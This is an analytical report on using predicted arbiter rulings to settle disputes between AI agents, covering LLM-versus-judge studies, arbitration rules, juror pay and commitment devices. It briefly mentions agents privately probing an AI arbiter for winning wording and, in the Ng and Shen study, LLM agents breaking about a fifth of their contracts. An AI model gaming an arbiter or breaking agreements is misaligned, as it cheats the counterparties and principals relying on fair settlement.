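These figures probably overstate how well the models can forecast a vote. The models could search the web, and the only safeguard was a prompt instruction to ignore anything published after the vote. Wen and colleagues also give no base rate. If the answer was "No" in 80 percent of these disputes, always predicting "No" would have beaten both versions of GPT-4o. A better test would use disputes that were still open when the models made their predictions.

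Forecasting which contracts would end in dispute was much harder. The best of four models, given only each contract's rules and dates, was right 57 percent of the time on a sample in which half the contracts had been disputed.

### Using an AI judge to predict a human one

An agent could try to forecast a human arbiter by asking a language model to decide the case itself. Experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran suggest that this works badly. (Eric Posner is not the Posner whose 1973 model of litigation appeared earlier.)

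In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, but only 40 percent of the judges did. Overall, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in an earlier run of the experiment, while the judges did roughly the reverse.

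Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, or about 70 percent each time, while the actual share ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The actual percentages are rough because only about eight judges ruled on each version, but a forecast that hardly changes with the facts is no use for settling a particular dispute. Posner and Saran suspect that the model relied on a base rate, since appeal courts usually uphold the decision below.

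A better model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a judge. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident that 61 federal judges had already decided. The plaintiff's damages were $750,000. Kansas law capped them at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, across eight versions of the case, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

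GPT-5's answer would have been a perfect forecast of those judges' rulings in some versions and a nearly worthless one in others. In two versions every judge followed the law, and in another only 18 percent did. This seems to be partly because judges dislike capping an injured person's compensation. They applied the cap in 31 percent of their decisions, when the law called for it in 46 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, avoided the cap much as the judges did. Posner and Saran point out that one of the two legal tests leaves judges some discretion, so not every departure was an error. Whether a departure was an error doesn't matter to a forecaster, because the settlement depends on what the arbiter would do.

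An agent that faces a human arbiter should therefore start from that arbiter's past rulings, or those of similar arbiters, and treat a model's own opinion of the case as only one input.

### Sampling an AI arbiter

If the arbiter is an AI system, the agents can run a copy of it on the case file several times before the hearing and use the share of trial rulings in the claimant's favour as the estimated probability that the claimant will win. These rulings show what the arbiter would do, provided that the real hearing uses the same model, instructions and file. A model's trial rulings are weaker evidence about a human arbiter, because they show only what the model would do.

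A small sample of the arbiter's rulings gives an imprecise estimate. If the arbiter would favour the claimant in 60 percent of runs, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 points, and in a sample of 1,000 by about 1.5. Two honest agents that each ran the arbiter 20 times would typically differ by about 15 points by chance. If hearings are cheap, that gap would prevent a settlement, so the agents should draw one sample together and both accept it.

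Running an arbiter 20 times to avoid one formal hearing makes sense if the hearing requires something a trial run doesn't, such as a fee or a human reviewer. Sampling also keeps the outcome from depending on the randomness of a single ruling, which could matter a good deal to a small firm.

The consistency of rulings between runs depends heavily on the case and the model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of their 500 questions 20 times in identical words, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in the weight they gave each argument. Small differences in how a company's servers carry out the arithmetic may change the answer in a close case.

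GPT-5, by contrast, never varied in the car-accident case. That may be because it is a better model, or because the case, unlike a split appeal, had a clear legal answer. But 25 identical rulings on one version of a case don't prove that the next will be the same. An arbiter that rules the other way 11 percent of the time would still give 25 identical rulings about one time in twenty.

Eric Posner doesn't want AI systems to decide close cases. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted a human to flip the coin in those cases, "so we can argue about it". His concern is about who should give a ruling, so it applies less when two companies use the predicted odds of a ruling to agree on a settlement amount.

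If an arbiter always gives the same ruling on the same file, one run is enough to predict the ruling, and the only uncertainty is what the file will contain. An agent that runs the arbiter before seeing its opponent's case can get a misleading answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the side that made more arguments won more often with 15 of the 20 model judges. Trial runs should therefore use both sides' final submissions. Private trial runs also let an agent search for wording that wins.

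The instructions to the arbiter can affect its ruling as much as the evidence. In the war-crimes case, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no measurable effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, precedent mattered more than before, and GPT-4o became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant than of the unsympathetic one. Posner and Saran see this as a step towards human judging because sympathy now had an effect, but the human judges had been more likely to endorse the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. Agents that paraphrase the arbiter's instructions in their trial runs may therefore get different rulings from those the actual arbiter would give.

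Changing the model can shift rulings even further. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The systems were advising one party, not ruling on a dispute, but an arbiter's view of a breach could also depend on the model.

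Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, gave different language models the same 99 real complaints and the same instructions. The complaints came from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and panels of human jurors had already decided them. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by Federico Ast and two colleagues at Kleros and published by Wolters Kluwer, describes the test.

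| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Ast and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the jurors' results. They compare only totals, though, and two judges can have the same total while favouring different customers. They don't report how often either model agreed with the jurors case by case. They also don't report how often the two models agreed with each other, but the totals mean it must have been in between 82 and 88 of the 99 cases.

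The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases, or 89 percent, only three more than if Opus 4.7 had been compared with a program that always ruled for the company. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, only four also won under Opus 4.8, while one customer who lost under Opus 4.7 won under Opus 4.8. In one of the reversed cases, a customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim.

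More trial runs would not have warned those customers, because every run of Opus 4.7 would have reflected its more generous view of the burden of proof. Ast and colleagues suggest panels of several models to average out such leanings. This should help with quirks particular to one model, but less with leanings that many models share. For example, most of the models in Posner and Saran's war-crimes test decided more like students than like judges. *Large Language Models as Jurors*, from NYU Shanghai, describes a study of sexual assault cases in which several models were more consistent than human jurors and also more reluctant to convict.

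Agents that plan to settle disputes by predicting an AI arbiter's ruling should name the arbiter's exact model version and instructions in their contract. If the developer withdraws that version before a dispute arises, the agents can run its replacement on a set of old disputes to see which way the rulings have shifted.

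## Which rules should the arbiter follow?

A contract that names an arbiter can also limit what the arbiter may award, and those limits affect how the parties bargain before any hearing. So far, the arbiter in the dataset dispute has had to order a full refund or none. Suppose the contract allows partial refunds and both agents expect an award of around $6,000. The contract could let the arbiter set the amount, as in conventional arbitration, or require her to choose between the buyer's last demand and the seller's last offer, as in final-offer arbitration.

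### Do arbiters split the difference?

The usual worry about conventional arbitration is that arbiters award the midpoint between the two sides' last positions. If they did, each agent would gain 50 cents for every extra dollar it demanded and lose 50 cents for every dollar it conceded. Both would then do best to hold extreme positions and wait for the hearing. Labour economists call this the chilling effect.

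Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested the worry on practising arbitrators. They posted 25 invented wage disputes to 584 people, and 64 sent back usable decisions, 1,522 in all. Each case gave the union's and the employer's last offers, and facts such as inflation, pay rises at similar firms and the employer's finances. The offers varied independently of the facts so that the influence of each could be measured separately.

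When the offers were an average distance apart, the arbitrators put about 86 percent of the weight on the facts and the rest on the offers. If the two offers share that remainder equally, demanding an extra dollar adds about 7 cents to the award, instead of the 50 cents it would add if the arbitrators split the difference. They also gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart, which makes extreme demands even less rewarding. When the same arbitrators had to choose one of the two offers, they tended to pick the one closer to the award they thought the facts supported, and they interpreted the facts in nearly the same way. A forecaster who has learned an arbiter's habits under one procedure can therefore probably use them to predict rulings under the other.

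Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He objected that the invented offers were sometimes absurd given the facts. He also objected that a quarter of the awards exactly matched one of the offers, which looks like strong evidence that offers matter. For his own test, he abridged four real disputes over police pay in New Jersey and sent different arbitrators the same file with different final offers. In two versions of the North Bergen case, the town offered no raise. The average award was 4.3 percent when the union asked for 9 percent and 7.0 percent when it asked for 14. Across all 55 decisions, raising the midpoint of the offers by one point raised the award by 0.88 points, and Bloom could detect no further influence from the facts.

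Only nine arbitrators decided those two versions of North Bergen, and nobody paid them, so some may have put little effort into their rulings. But both studies could be right. Bloom's offers were realistic, so they contained information about what each side would accept, while Farber and Bazerman's offers did not. An arbitrator who wants both sides to hire her again has good reason to use that information.

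With an AI arbiter, the agents can avoid most of this problem by keeping their offers out of the file. American courts already exclude settlement offers from evidence in civil cases. The agents can also repeat Bloom's test cheaply by running the arbiter on one file with several pairs of offers. The sum claimed is harder to hide, so a buyer might still gain by inflating it.

### Why final offers don't meet

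Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to counter the chilling effect. Under this rule, an extreme offer is likely to lose to a reasonable one, so he expected both sides to move towards the middle and settle. Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, credit Farber, and Brams and Merrill, with working out how far the two sides should move.

Let the buyer demand a and the seller offer b. The arbiter has some view z of the right refund and picks whichever figure is closer to it, so the buyer's demand wins if z is above the midpoint k = (a + b)/2. The agents don't know z, but they agree on its distribution. F(k) is the probability that z is below k, f is the density, and m is the median. The seller pays, on average,

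bF(k) + a(1 − F(k)).

If the buyer raises its demand by a dollar, it gains that dollar whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(k). But the midpoint also rises by 50 cents, which turns a few wins into losses, each costing the buyer a − b. The buyer should keep raising its demand until the gain and the loss are equal:

1 − F(k) = (a − b)f(k)/2.

By the same reasoning, the seller should lower its offer until

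F(k) = (a − b)f(k)/2.

Both conditions can hold only if F(k) is one half, which puts the midpoint at the median. The gap between the offers is then 1/f(m), so the two offers are

m ± 1/(2f(m)).

For a normal distribution, 1/(2f(m)) is about 1.25 standard deviations. If the agents expect the arbiter to consider 6,000 dollars fair, with a standard deviation of 800 dollars, the seller should offer about 4,997 dollars and the buyer should demand about 7,003.

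The offers can't meet, because an agent that moves away from a shared figure risks almost nothing. If both were at 6,000 dollars and the buyer raised its demand to 6,100, it would gain 100 dollars about half the time and get the seller's 6,000 the rest of the time. The risk becomes serious only once the offers are well apart, and better prediction reduces the gap at which this happens. If the standard deviation falls to 200 dollars, a small change in the midpoint changes the outcome much more often, and the offers move in to about 5,749 and 6,251.

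All of this assumes that the arbiter's view can fall anywhere around a central value. If the arbiter would only favour a full refund or none, the buyer's best demand under final-offer arbitration is still 10,000 dollars and the seller's best offer is still zero.

### Two attempts to make the offers meet

Brams and Merrill later proposed combined arbitration, which *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson 2004) describes and tests. If the arbiter's view lies between the two offers, the closer offer wins. If it lies outside them, that view becomes the award. This reduces the reward for a high demand, because the buyer receives the arbiter's view whenever it is above the demand, and raising the demand no longer helps in those cases. If the arbiter's view follows a single-peaked distribution such as the normal distribution, both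 sides do better by moving their offers inwards until they meet at the median.

Under amended final-offer arbitration, devised by Dao-Zhi Zeng, the offer closer to the arbiter's preferred sum still wins, but the loser's offer determines the award. The award differs from the arbiter's preferred sum by as much as the losing offer does, but in the winner's favour. Suppose the arbiter favours 6,200 dollars, the buyer demands 6,500 and the seller offers 4,500. The buyer wins, and because the seller's offer was 1,700 dollars too low, the award is 7,900. Agents have no reason to exaggerate, because doing so doesn't improve the award if they win and makes it worse if they lose.

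Deck and colleagues tested the amended rule on 64 students, who divided 100 experimental dollars in pairs. For the first 15 rounds, the pairs went straight to arbitration. For the next 10, they had a minute to settle first, and going to arbitration cost each student 15 dollars. Pairs settled 93 percent of the time under the amended rule and 75 percent under ordinary final-offer arbitration. When they had to go to arbitration, students under the amended rule demanded about 51 dollars on average, close to the predicted 50. Students under the ordinary rule demanded about 56 dollars, well below the predicted 100.

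The amended rule looks promising, but Deck and colleagues did not compare it with conventional arbitration, and it can award a claimant more than they asked for. If a buyer demanded 10,000 dollars, the seller offered 2,000 and the arbiter favoured 9,000, the buyer would receive 16,000. Few companies would sign a contract under which a 10,000-dollar claim could cost that much. Capping the award at the sum claimed would fix this but weaken the penalty for extreme offers.

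### Which rule leads to fewer disputes?

Having any kind of arbiter seems to make people settle less often. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, had pairs bargain over a number that determined how much each of them earned. 11 percent of negotiations failed when failure left both with nothing, compared with 34 percent when it led to conventional arbitration. This is unsurprising, since pairs lose much less money by failing to agree when they have arbitration.

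The results on final-offer arbitration conflict, apparently because the experiments used different kinds of arbiter. Ashenfelter and colleagues used a computer that drew a settlement value at random from a fixed distribution, and the dispute rate was about 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under a comparable version of conventional arbitration. Dickinson used the same kind of arbiter with 48 pairs of students, who played 20 two-minute rounds over 2 dollars and could exchange only numbers. Disputes were least common under conventional arbitration and most common under combined arbitration, which in theory should have had the fewest. The difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration was of borderline statistical significance.

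Dickinson attributes this to optimism. He had shown every student the same table of 100 past draws, which averaged about 500. In later, similar experiments, he asked people what they expected. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524. Someone who is optimistic about the arbiter's view also thinks her own offer is closer to it, so she expects that she will probably win in final-offer arbitration.

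Dickinson's results also cast doubt on the theory of final offers. In final-offer experiments, the offers were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But Dickinson found them about equally far apart under combined arbitration, where in theory they should have met, so the match may be a coincidence.

These experiments left out the problem that final-offer arbitration was supposed to solve, because a computer that draws numbers at random can't be swayed by an extreme demand. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, included this problem by using graduate students as arbiters. Under each procedure, 50 pairs divided a sum worth about 13 euros, and the arbiter saw the record of their offers. The dispute rate was 8 percent without arbitration, 34 percent under conventional arbitration and 14 percent under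 final-offer arbitration.

The arbiters' decisions suggest why. In 12 of the 17 disputes under conventional arbitration, one side opened with a much more ambitious claim than the other. The arbiter gave the ambitious side more than half in 11 of those 12, and about 58 percent on average. Under final-offer arbitration, the arbiter chose the offer closer to an even split in all seven disputes. But final offers might work less well in a dispute over mislabelled data, which usually doesn't have an obvious fair answer the way splitting a gift of money does.

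None of these experiments let one side know more about the case than the other, as a seller with a private audit would. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports 1,530 negotiations among 204 students in which the claimant knew whether its case was strong or weak, while the respondent knew only that one case in three was strong. The respondent made a single offer, and if the claimant refused it, arbitration cost each side 75 cents.

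The timing of the final offers mattered a great deal. When the two sides had to submit them before negotiating, 37 percent of negotiations ended in a dispute, about the same as the 41 percent under conventional arbitration. When they submitted them only after negotiations had failed, 56 percent did. In that version, a respondent whose offer has just been refused tends to assume that the claimant's case is strong, and so submits a generous final offer. A claimant with a weak case can take advantage of this, so it should refuse anything below 1.80 dollars, compared with 1.00 under conventional arbitration. Many respondents failed to allow for that, and 35 percent of their offers were too low to tempt even a claimant with a weak case.

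| Share of negotiations ending in a dispute | No arbitration | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues, computer arbiter | 11 percent | 34 percent | about 10 points above comparable conventional |
| Kritikos, human arbiters | 8 percent | 34 percent | 14 percent |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, computer arbiter, one side better informed | not tested | 41 percent | 37 percent if offers come first, 56 percent if they come last |

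If a human arbiter might split the difference, final-offer arbitration seems worth trying, provided the agents exchange final offers and then negotiate. The American Arbitration Association's default rules for final-offer arbitration already allow this, because the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing. If the arbiter is an AI that never sees the offers, conventional arbitration is simpler and probably no worse. Neither rule guarantees that few disputes will reach the arbiter. The US process for surprise medical bills uses final-offer arbitration and is overloaded.

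### Does a predictable arbiter remove a reason to settle?

Ashenfelter and colleagues also found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration when the awards were more variable. People who dislike risk will accept a worse settlement to avoid an unpredictable arbiter. This complicates any plan to settle disputes by prediction, because a good prediction removes the risk that gives them this reason to settle.

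The size of the loss depends on the dispute. The risk-averse buyer in the earlier example would give up about 710 dollars to avoid the gamble between a full refund and none, but only about 16 if the award had a mean of 6,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 800. The agents still have plenty of reason to settle if a hearing costs 2,000 dollars, but if it costs a few cents, fear of a bad ruling may have been their only reason.

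Farber and Katz argued in 1979 that telling the parties more about a likely award would be counterproductive for this reason. Dickinson and Hunnicutt's *Nonbinding Recommendations* tested the idea with 77 pairs of bargainers and a computer arbiter. Halfway through some of the rounds, the computer suggested a settlement. In one version, the suggestion had no effect on the eventual award, so it could not make the arbiter more predictable. Disputes were still less common than without a suggestion, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The suggestion seems to have given both sides a number to converge on.

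Suggestions that did affect the award had mixed results. Disputes were most common when the suggestion and the arbiter's own view counted equally, and significantly less common when the suggestion made up 80 percent of the award. Dickinson and Hunnicutt speculate that an even mixture felt safest, because one bad draw could offset another, and that this made people more willing to risk arbitration.

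In a later review, *Alternative dispute resolution*, Dickinson (2014) concludes that optimism is a bigger obstacle to settlement than attitudes to risk, and recommends a non-binding stage before arbitration. For the dataset dispute, it would be better to go further and make the prediction the default settlement. Even an agent that doesn't fear the arbiter has reason to accept the default if it sees that a hearing would bring no more on average and would cost something.

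This works only if the agents share the prediction. Dickinson's bargainers had all seen the same past awards and still disagreed about the next one. If the dataset agents were just as optimistic, relative to the size of their dispute, the buyer would expect about 6,320 dollars and the seller about 5,550. With a default of 6,000, neither would object if hearings cost them 800 and 1,200 dollars, but both would if hearings cost 80 and 120. So when hearings are cheap, giving two agents the arbiter's record is not enough, and they need to accept one forecaster's figure.

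### From a probability to an award

When the arbiter can only grant or refuse a refund, the prediction is a probability, and the contract has to set how that probability determines the payment. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have raised this question about algorithmic judges. The main options are to pay in proportion to the chance of winning, or to pay all or nothing depending on which side would probably have won.

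The all-or-nothing rule works poorly as a default. If the buyer has a 60 percent chance of winning, the rule would make the seller pay 10,000 dollars. The seller would object, because a hearing would cost it only 7,200 on average, including its own costs. Neither side would have a reason to object if the seller paid 60 percent of the claim instead. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the seller would accept paying in full only if the buyer's chance were at least 88 percent, and the buyer would accept receiving nothing only if its chance were 8 percent or less. Between those figures, one side would do better by going to the arbiter.

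If the prediction replaces the ruling and nobody can object, the choice between proportional and all-or-nothing payment is less obvious. Suppose a marketplace faces 100 disputes like this one. If the chance of a refund in each is 60 percent, the arbiter would have ordered about $600,000 in refunds. Proportional payment costs the marketplace the same amount, while all-or-nothing payment costs it $1 million. If the chance is 45 percent, the arbiter would have ordered about $450,000, but all-or-nothing payment costs the marketplace nothing. Under all-or-nothing payment, a seller could therefore save money by making its labels just good enough to keep every forecast under 50 percent.

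The all-or-nothing rule also gives both sides a strong reason to fight over close cases, because moving a forecast from 49 to 51 percent is worth 10,000 dollars, while moving it from 60 to 90 percent is worth nothing. Under proportional payment, every percentage point is worth 100 dollars, so neither side has more reason to fight over a close case than any other.

The best argument on the other side is fairness to the individual buyer. Suppose the 60 percent reflects doubt about a fact, such as whether the buyer's own software scrambled the labels. Either it did or it didn't, so paying 6,000 dollars is certain to be wrong, while a full refund is probably right. This objection is weaker if everyone agrees on the facts and the doubt is about how strictly the arbiter will read "high-quality labels", because there may then be no correct amount.

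Proportional payment would also reward very weak claims. A 3 percent chance of winning would bring 300 dollars to a buyer who would not have spent 800 dollars on a hearing to pursue the claim. An agent could file such a claim after every purchase. The contract could prevent this by paying nothing when the predicted chance is too low to justify a hearing (below 8 percent in this dispute). With that exception, proportional payment seems the better rule for large numbers of small disputes, because it keeps the average cost of selling bad data close to what the arbiter would have imposed.

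### Paying jurors to match one another

The arbiter's pay can also distort rulings. Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators depended on both sides for future work, which gave them a reason to avoid offending either. Kritikos paid his arbiters a flat fee, and most of them did careful calculations anyway. But none had to decide more than two cases, and a juror who decides hundreds might not calculate as carefully.

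Jurors in Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, put down a deposit, and those who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't. This is meant to reward correct rulings, on the assumption that the correct answer is the easiest one for strangers to agree on. But the rule pays jurors for predicting each other's votes, so two agents that forecast the panel's ruling would be forecasting the results of those predictions. If everyone knows that panels tend to favour companies, a juror who thinks the customer is right can lose money by voting for the customer.

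The rule can also make it unprofitable to read the file. Suppose a platform pays each juror 10 dollars for matching one randomly chosen colleague. Careful jurors favour the respondent in 80 percent of cases and agree with each other 90 percent of the time. Among careful colleagues, a careful juror earns an average of 9 dollars a case, and a juror who always votes for the respondent without reading the file earns 8. If reading takes more than a dollar's worth of time, the juror is better off not reading. If every juror votes for the respondent without reading, the votes always match and each juror earns the full 10 dollars.

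The computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy for online data labelling in 2013. It pays two workers according to how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their answers on different items match. Two careful jurors agree on the same case 90 percent of the time, but their votes on different cases also match 68 percent of the time, because both usually favour the respondent. They therefore score 22 points. A juror who always votes for the respondent matches a colleague equally often on the same case and on different ones, and so scores zero, whether the colleague is careful or lazy. If a perfect score of 100 points pays 10 dollars, reading the file is now worth 2.20 dollars instead of 1.00, and a panel of lazy jurors earns nothing.

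This again gives jurors a reason to look at the file, but not necessarily to judge it well. If two jurors both favour whichever side wrote more, their verdicts on the same case will match more often than their verdicts on different cases, and the rule will reward them for it. This problem could be severe with AI jurors, since copies of one model share so many habits.

Spot checks by a trusted arbiter would tie jurors' pay to something outside the panel. The platform could send her a random tenth of cases and pay jurors only for matching her ruling. If reading the file raised a juror's chance of matching her from 80 to 90 percent, the platform would have to offer about 100 dollars per checked case to make a dollar's worth of reading worthwhile. That sounds expensive for human jurors, since it averages roughly 9 dollars per juror across all cases, checked or not. An AI juror that can read the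 file for a cent would need a bonus of only about a dollar per checked case, although its operator would still have to care about the money.

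## What makes agents keep to a predicted ruling?

Suppose the dataset companies agree at the time of the sale to settle any dispute at the predicted ruling. The buyer later complains, and the forecast is a 90 percent chance of a full refund, so the seller owes 9,000 dollars. If the arbiter can enforce a ruling, the seller can't simply refuse to pay, because a hearing would cost it 10,200 dollars on average. But a hearing would be worth only 8,200 dollars to the buyer, so the seller can break the agreement, offer 8,400 and expect the buyer to accept. If nobody can enforce a ruling, the seller can keep all 10,000 dollars. The buyer is also tempted to break the agreement if the forecast is 10 percent, because it would receive only 1,000 dollars under the agreement, while the seller would pay up to 2,200 to avoid a hearing.

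When both agents hold out for more than the forecast gives them, haggling and hearings can use up most of what a settlement would save. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent earns 3 points if both accept the forecast and 1 point if both hold out. If only one holds out, it earns 5 points and the other earns nothing. Holding out earns an agent more whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both hold out and earn 1 point each instead of 3.

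### Handing the decision to a mediator

The agents could let a third party decide for both of them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied what they call a mediator, a reliable entity that players can ask to act on their behalf. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and it can't force anyone to use it. (In ordinary usage, a mediator helps two sides agree and decides nothing.)

Here the rule would be to accept the forecast for both agents if both hand over their decisions, and to hold out on behalf of an agent if only that agent hands over its decision. The table adapts an example from Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* to the points above. The first number in each cell is what the agent on the left earns.

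| | Other accepts | Other holds out | Other uses mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the forecast | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Hold out | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Use the mediator | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent uses the mediator, using it too earns 3 points and holding out earns 1. Both using it is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its own choice. An agent also never earns less by using the mediator than by holding out. But both holding out is an equilibrium too, because using a mediator that the other agent ignores earns nothing extra. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that contracts have the same weakness, since nobody gains by signing if everyone expects everyone else to reject the contract.

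In the dataset dispute, the mediator could be a service that holds the purchase price in escrow. If both agents handed it the decision, the service would pay out the forecast sum, and if only one did, it would take that agent's case to the arbiter. The agents would have to hand over the decision before seeing the forecast, with no right to withdraw afterwards, because otherwise the side that did badly in the forecast would withdraw.

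### Programs that read each other

Two agents don't need a mediator if each can show the other how it will behave. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the other's text before acting. One possible program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both agents submit this program, they earn 3 points each. If only one does, its program defects and the other agent earns at most 1.

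This works only if the two texts match exactly, so two companies whose programs differed by a comma would both refuse to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program from earlier work that avoids this problem. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof that the other will find one. In the paper's simulations, where programs had only partial information about each other, more information made more cooperation sustainable.

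It is hard to predict what a real program will do. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament of such programs ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models may make this easier, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they could write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up an agent's model and tell whether the agent will keep a promise. It would be more practical for the companies to put the promise into a short program that controls the disputed money, and let both agents read the program.

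Commitments like these can support almost any deal, including very lopsided ones. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to hurt it. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves a similar result for voluntary commitments between two players. In the game above, each agent can secure 1 point. One agent could therefore submit a program that holds out two-thirds of the time and accepts the rest, as long as the other agent always accepts. The first agent would average 4⅓ points and the second 1, and the second could do no better by refusing.

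In the dataset dispute with a 60 percent forecast, the agents could commit to any sum from 5,200 to 7,200 dollars. A predicted ruling helps them choose among these sums, which the ability to make binding promises does not. If both programs settle at the forecast, the seller pays 6,000 dollars and the agents don't need to bargain over the amount.

### Binding and non-binding decisions

The third party's decision may or may not bind the two sides. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares three procedures. In negotiation, the parties only talk to each other. In mediation, they talk to a neutral third party, whose recommendation they can ignore. In arbitration, they commit to following the third party's decision. An arbitrator could always give the decision a mediator would have recommended, so the best binding procedure is at least as good as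 the best non-binding one.

Binding matters when a party may later learn something privately, as the seller does from its audit. Before the audit, the seller expects a hearing to cost 7,200 dollars on average, so it would commit to paying a forecast of 6,000. After a good result, it expects a hearing to cost 5,200 and would reject a recommendation of 6,000. A commitment made before the audit therefore settles a dispute that a later recommendation would not. The seller still doesn't have to overpay after a good result, because it can lower the forecast by disclosing the audit.

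A mediator who can't bind the parties can sometimes do as well as an arbitrator who can. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models conflicts between states, where an arbitrator usually can't enforce her decisions. In the model, a mediator who hears from both sides in confidence can achieve the same expected payoffs as an arbitrator with enforcement power, by making recommendations that don't reveal to a strong state that its opponent is weak. Direct talks can't match this because they aren't confidential. A forecaster for two agents could similarly take private evidence from each and publish only the final figure.

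The theory did less well in experiments with people. Participants were more honest with a mediator than with each other, but they didn't reach peaceful outcomes more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the best possible procedure. Even small departures from the truth undid the mediator's benefits. It seems safer for agents to bind themselves before a dispute, if they can, than to rely on both accepting a recommendation later.

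### Do AI agents keep their agreements?

Several experiments in 2026 gave language models mediators or contracts, though none used a predicted ruling. Tewolde and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games in which the group does best if players cooperate, but players are tempted not to. Before playing, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use. The contracts committed players to pay one another depending on how each acted, and the software made the payments automatically.

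The models scored 7 with no mechanism, 70 with a mediator and 80 with a contract, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored only 24 with a mediator. It sometimes identified the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population whose users gradually switched to the better-scoring models, the scores with both mechanisms reached nearly 100.

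Agents did much worse with contracts in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Ng and Shen had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods for 200 rounds. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, Ng and Shen also added programs that always cheated, and there were 16 by the end. The table shows the average total an honest agent earned under each arrangement.

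| Arrangement | Average total per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the trade | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

When both sides handed a trade to the mediator, which was free to use, neither could cheat. Contracts required a proposal, a review and a signature for every trade, so agents traded less than a quarter as often as they did with communication alone. They also broke 21.3 percent of the contracts that came due. The penalty for breaking a contract was fixed at 6 points, while each unit of a good was worth up to 3, so breaking a contract for more than two units could be profitable. A penalty for ignoring a predicted ruling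 should therefore rise with the sum owed.

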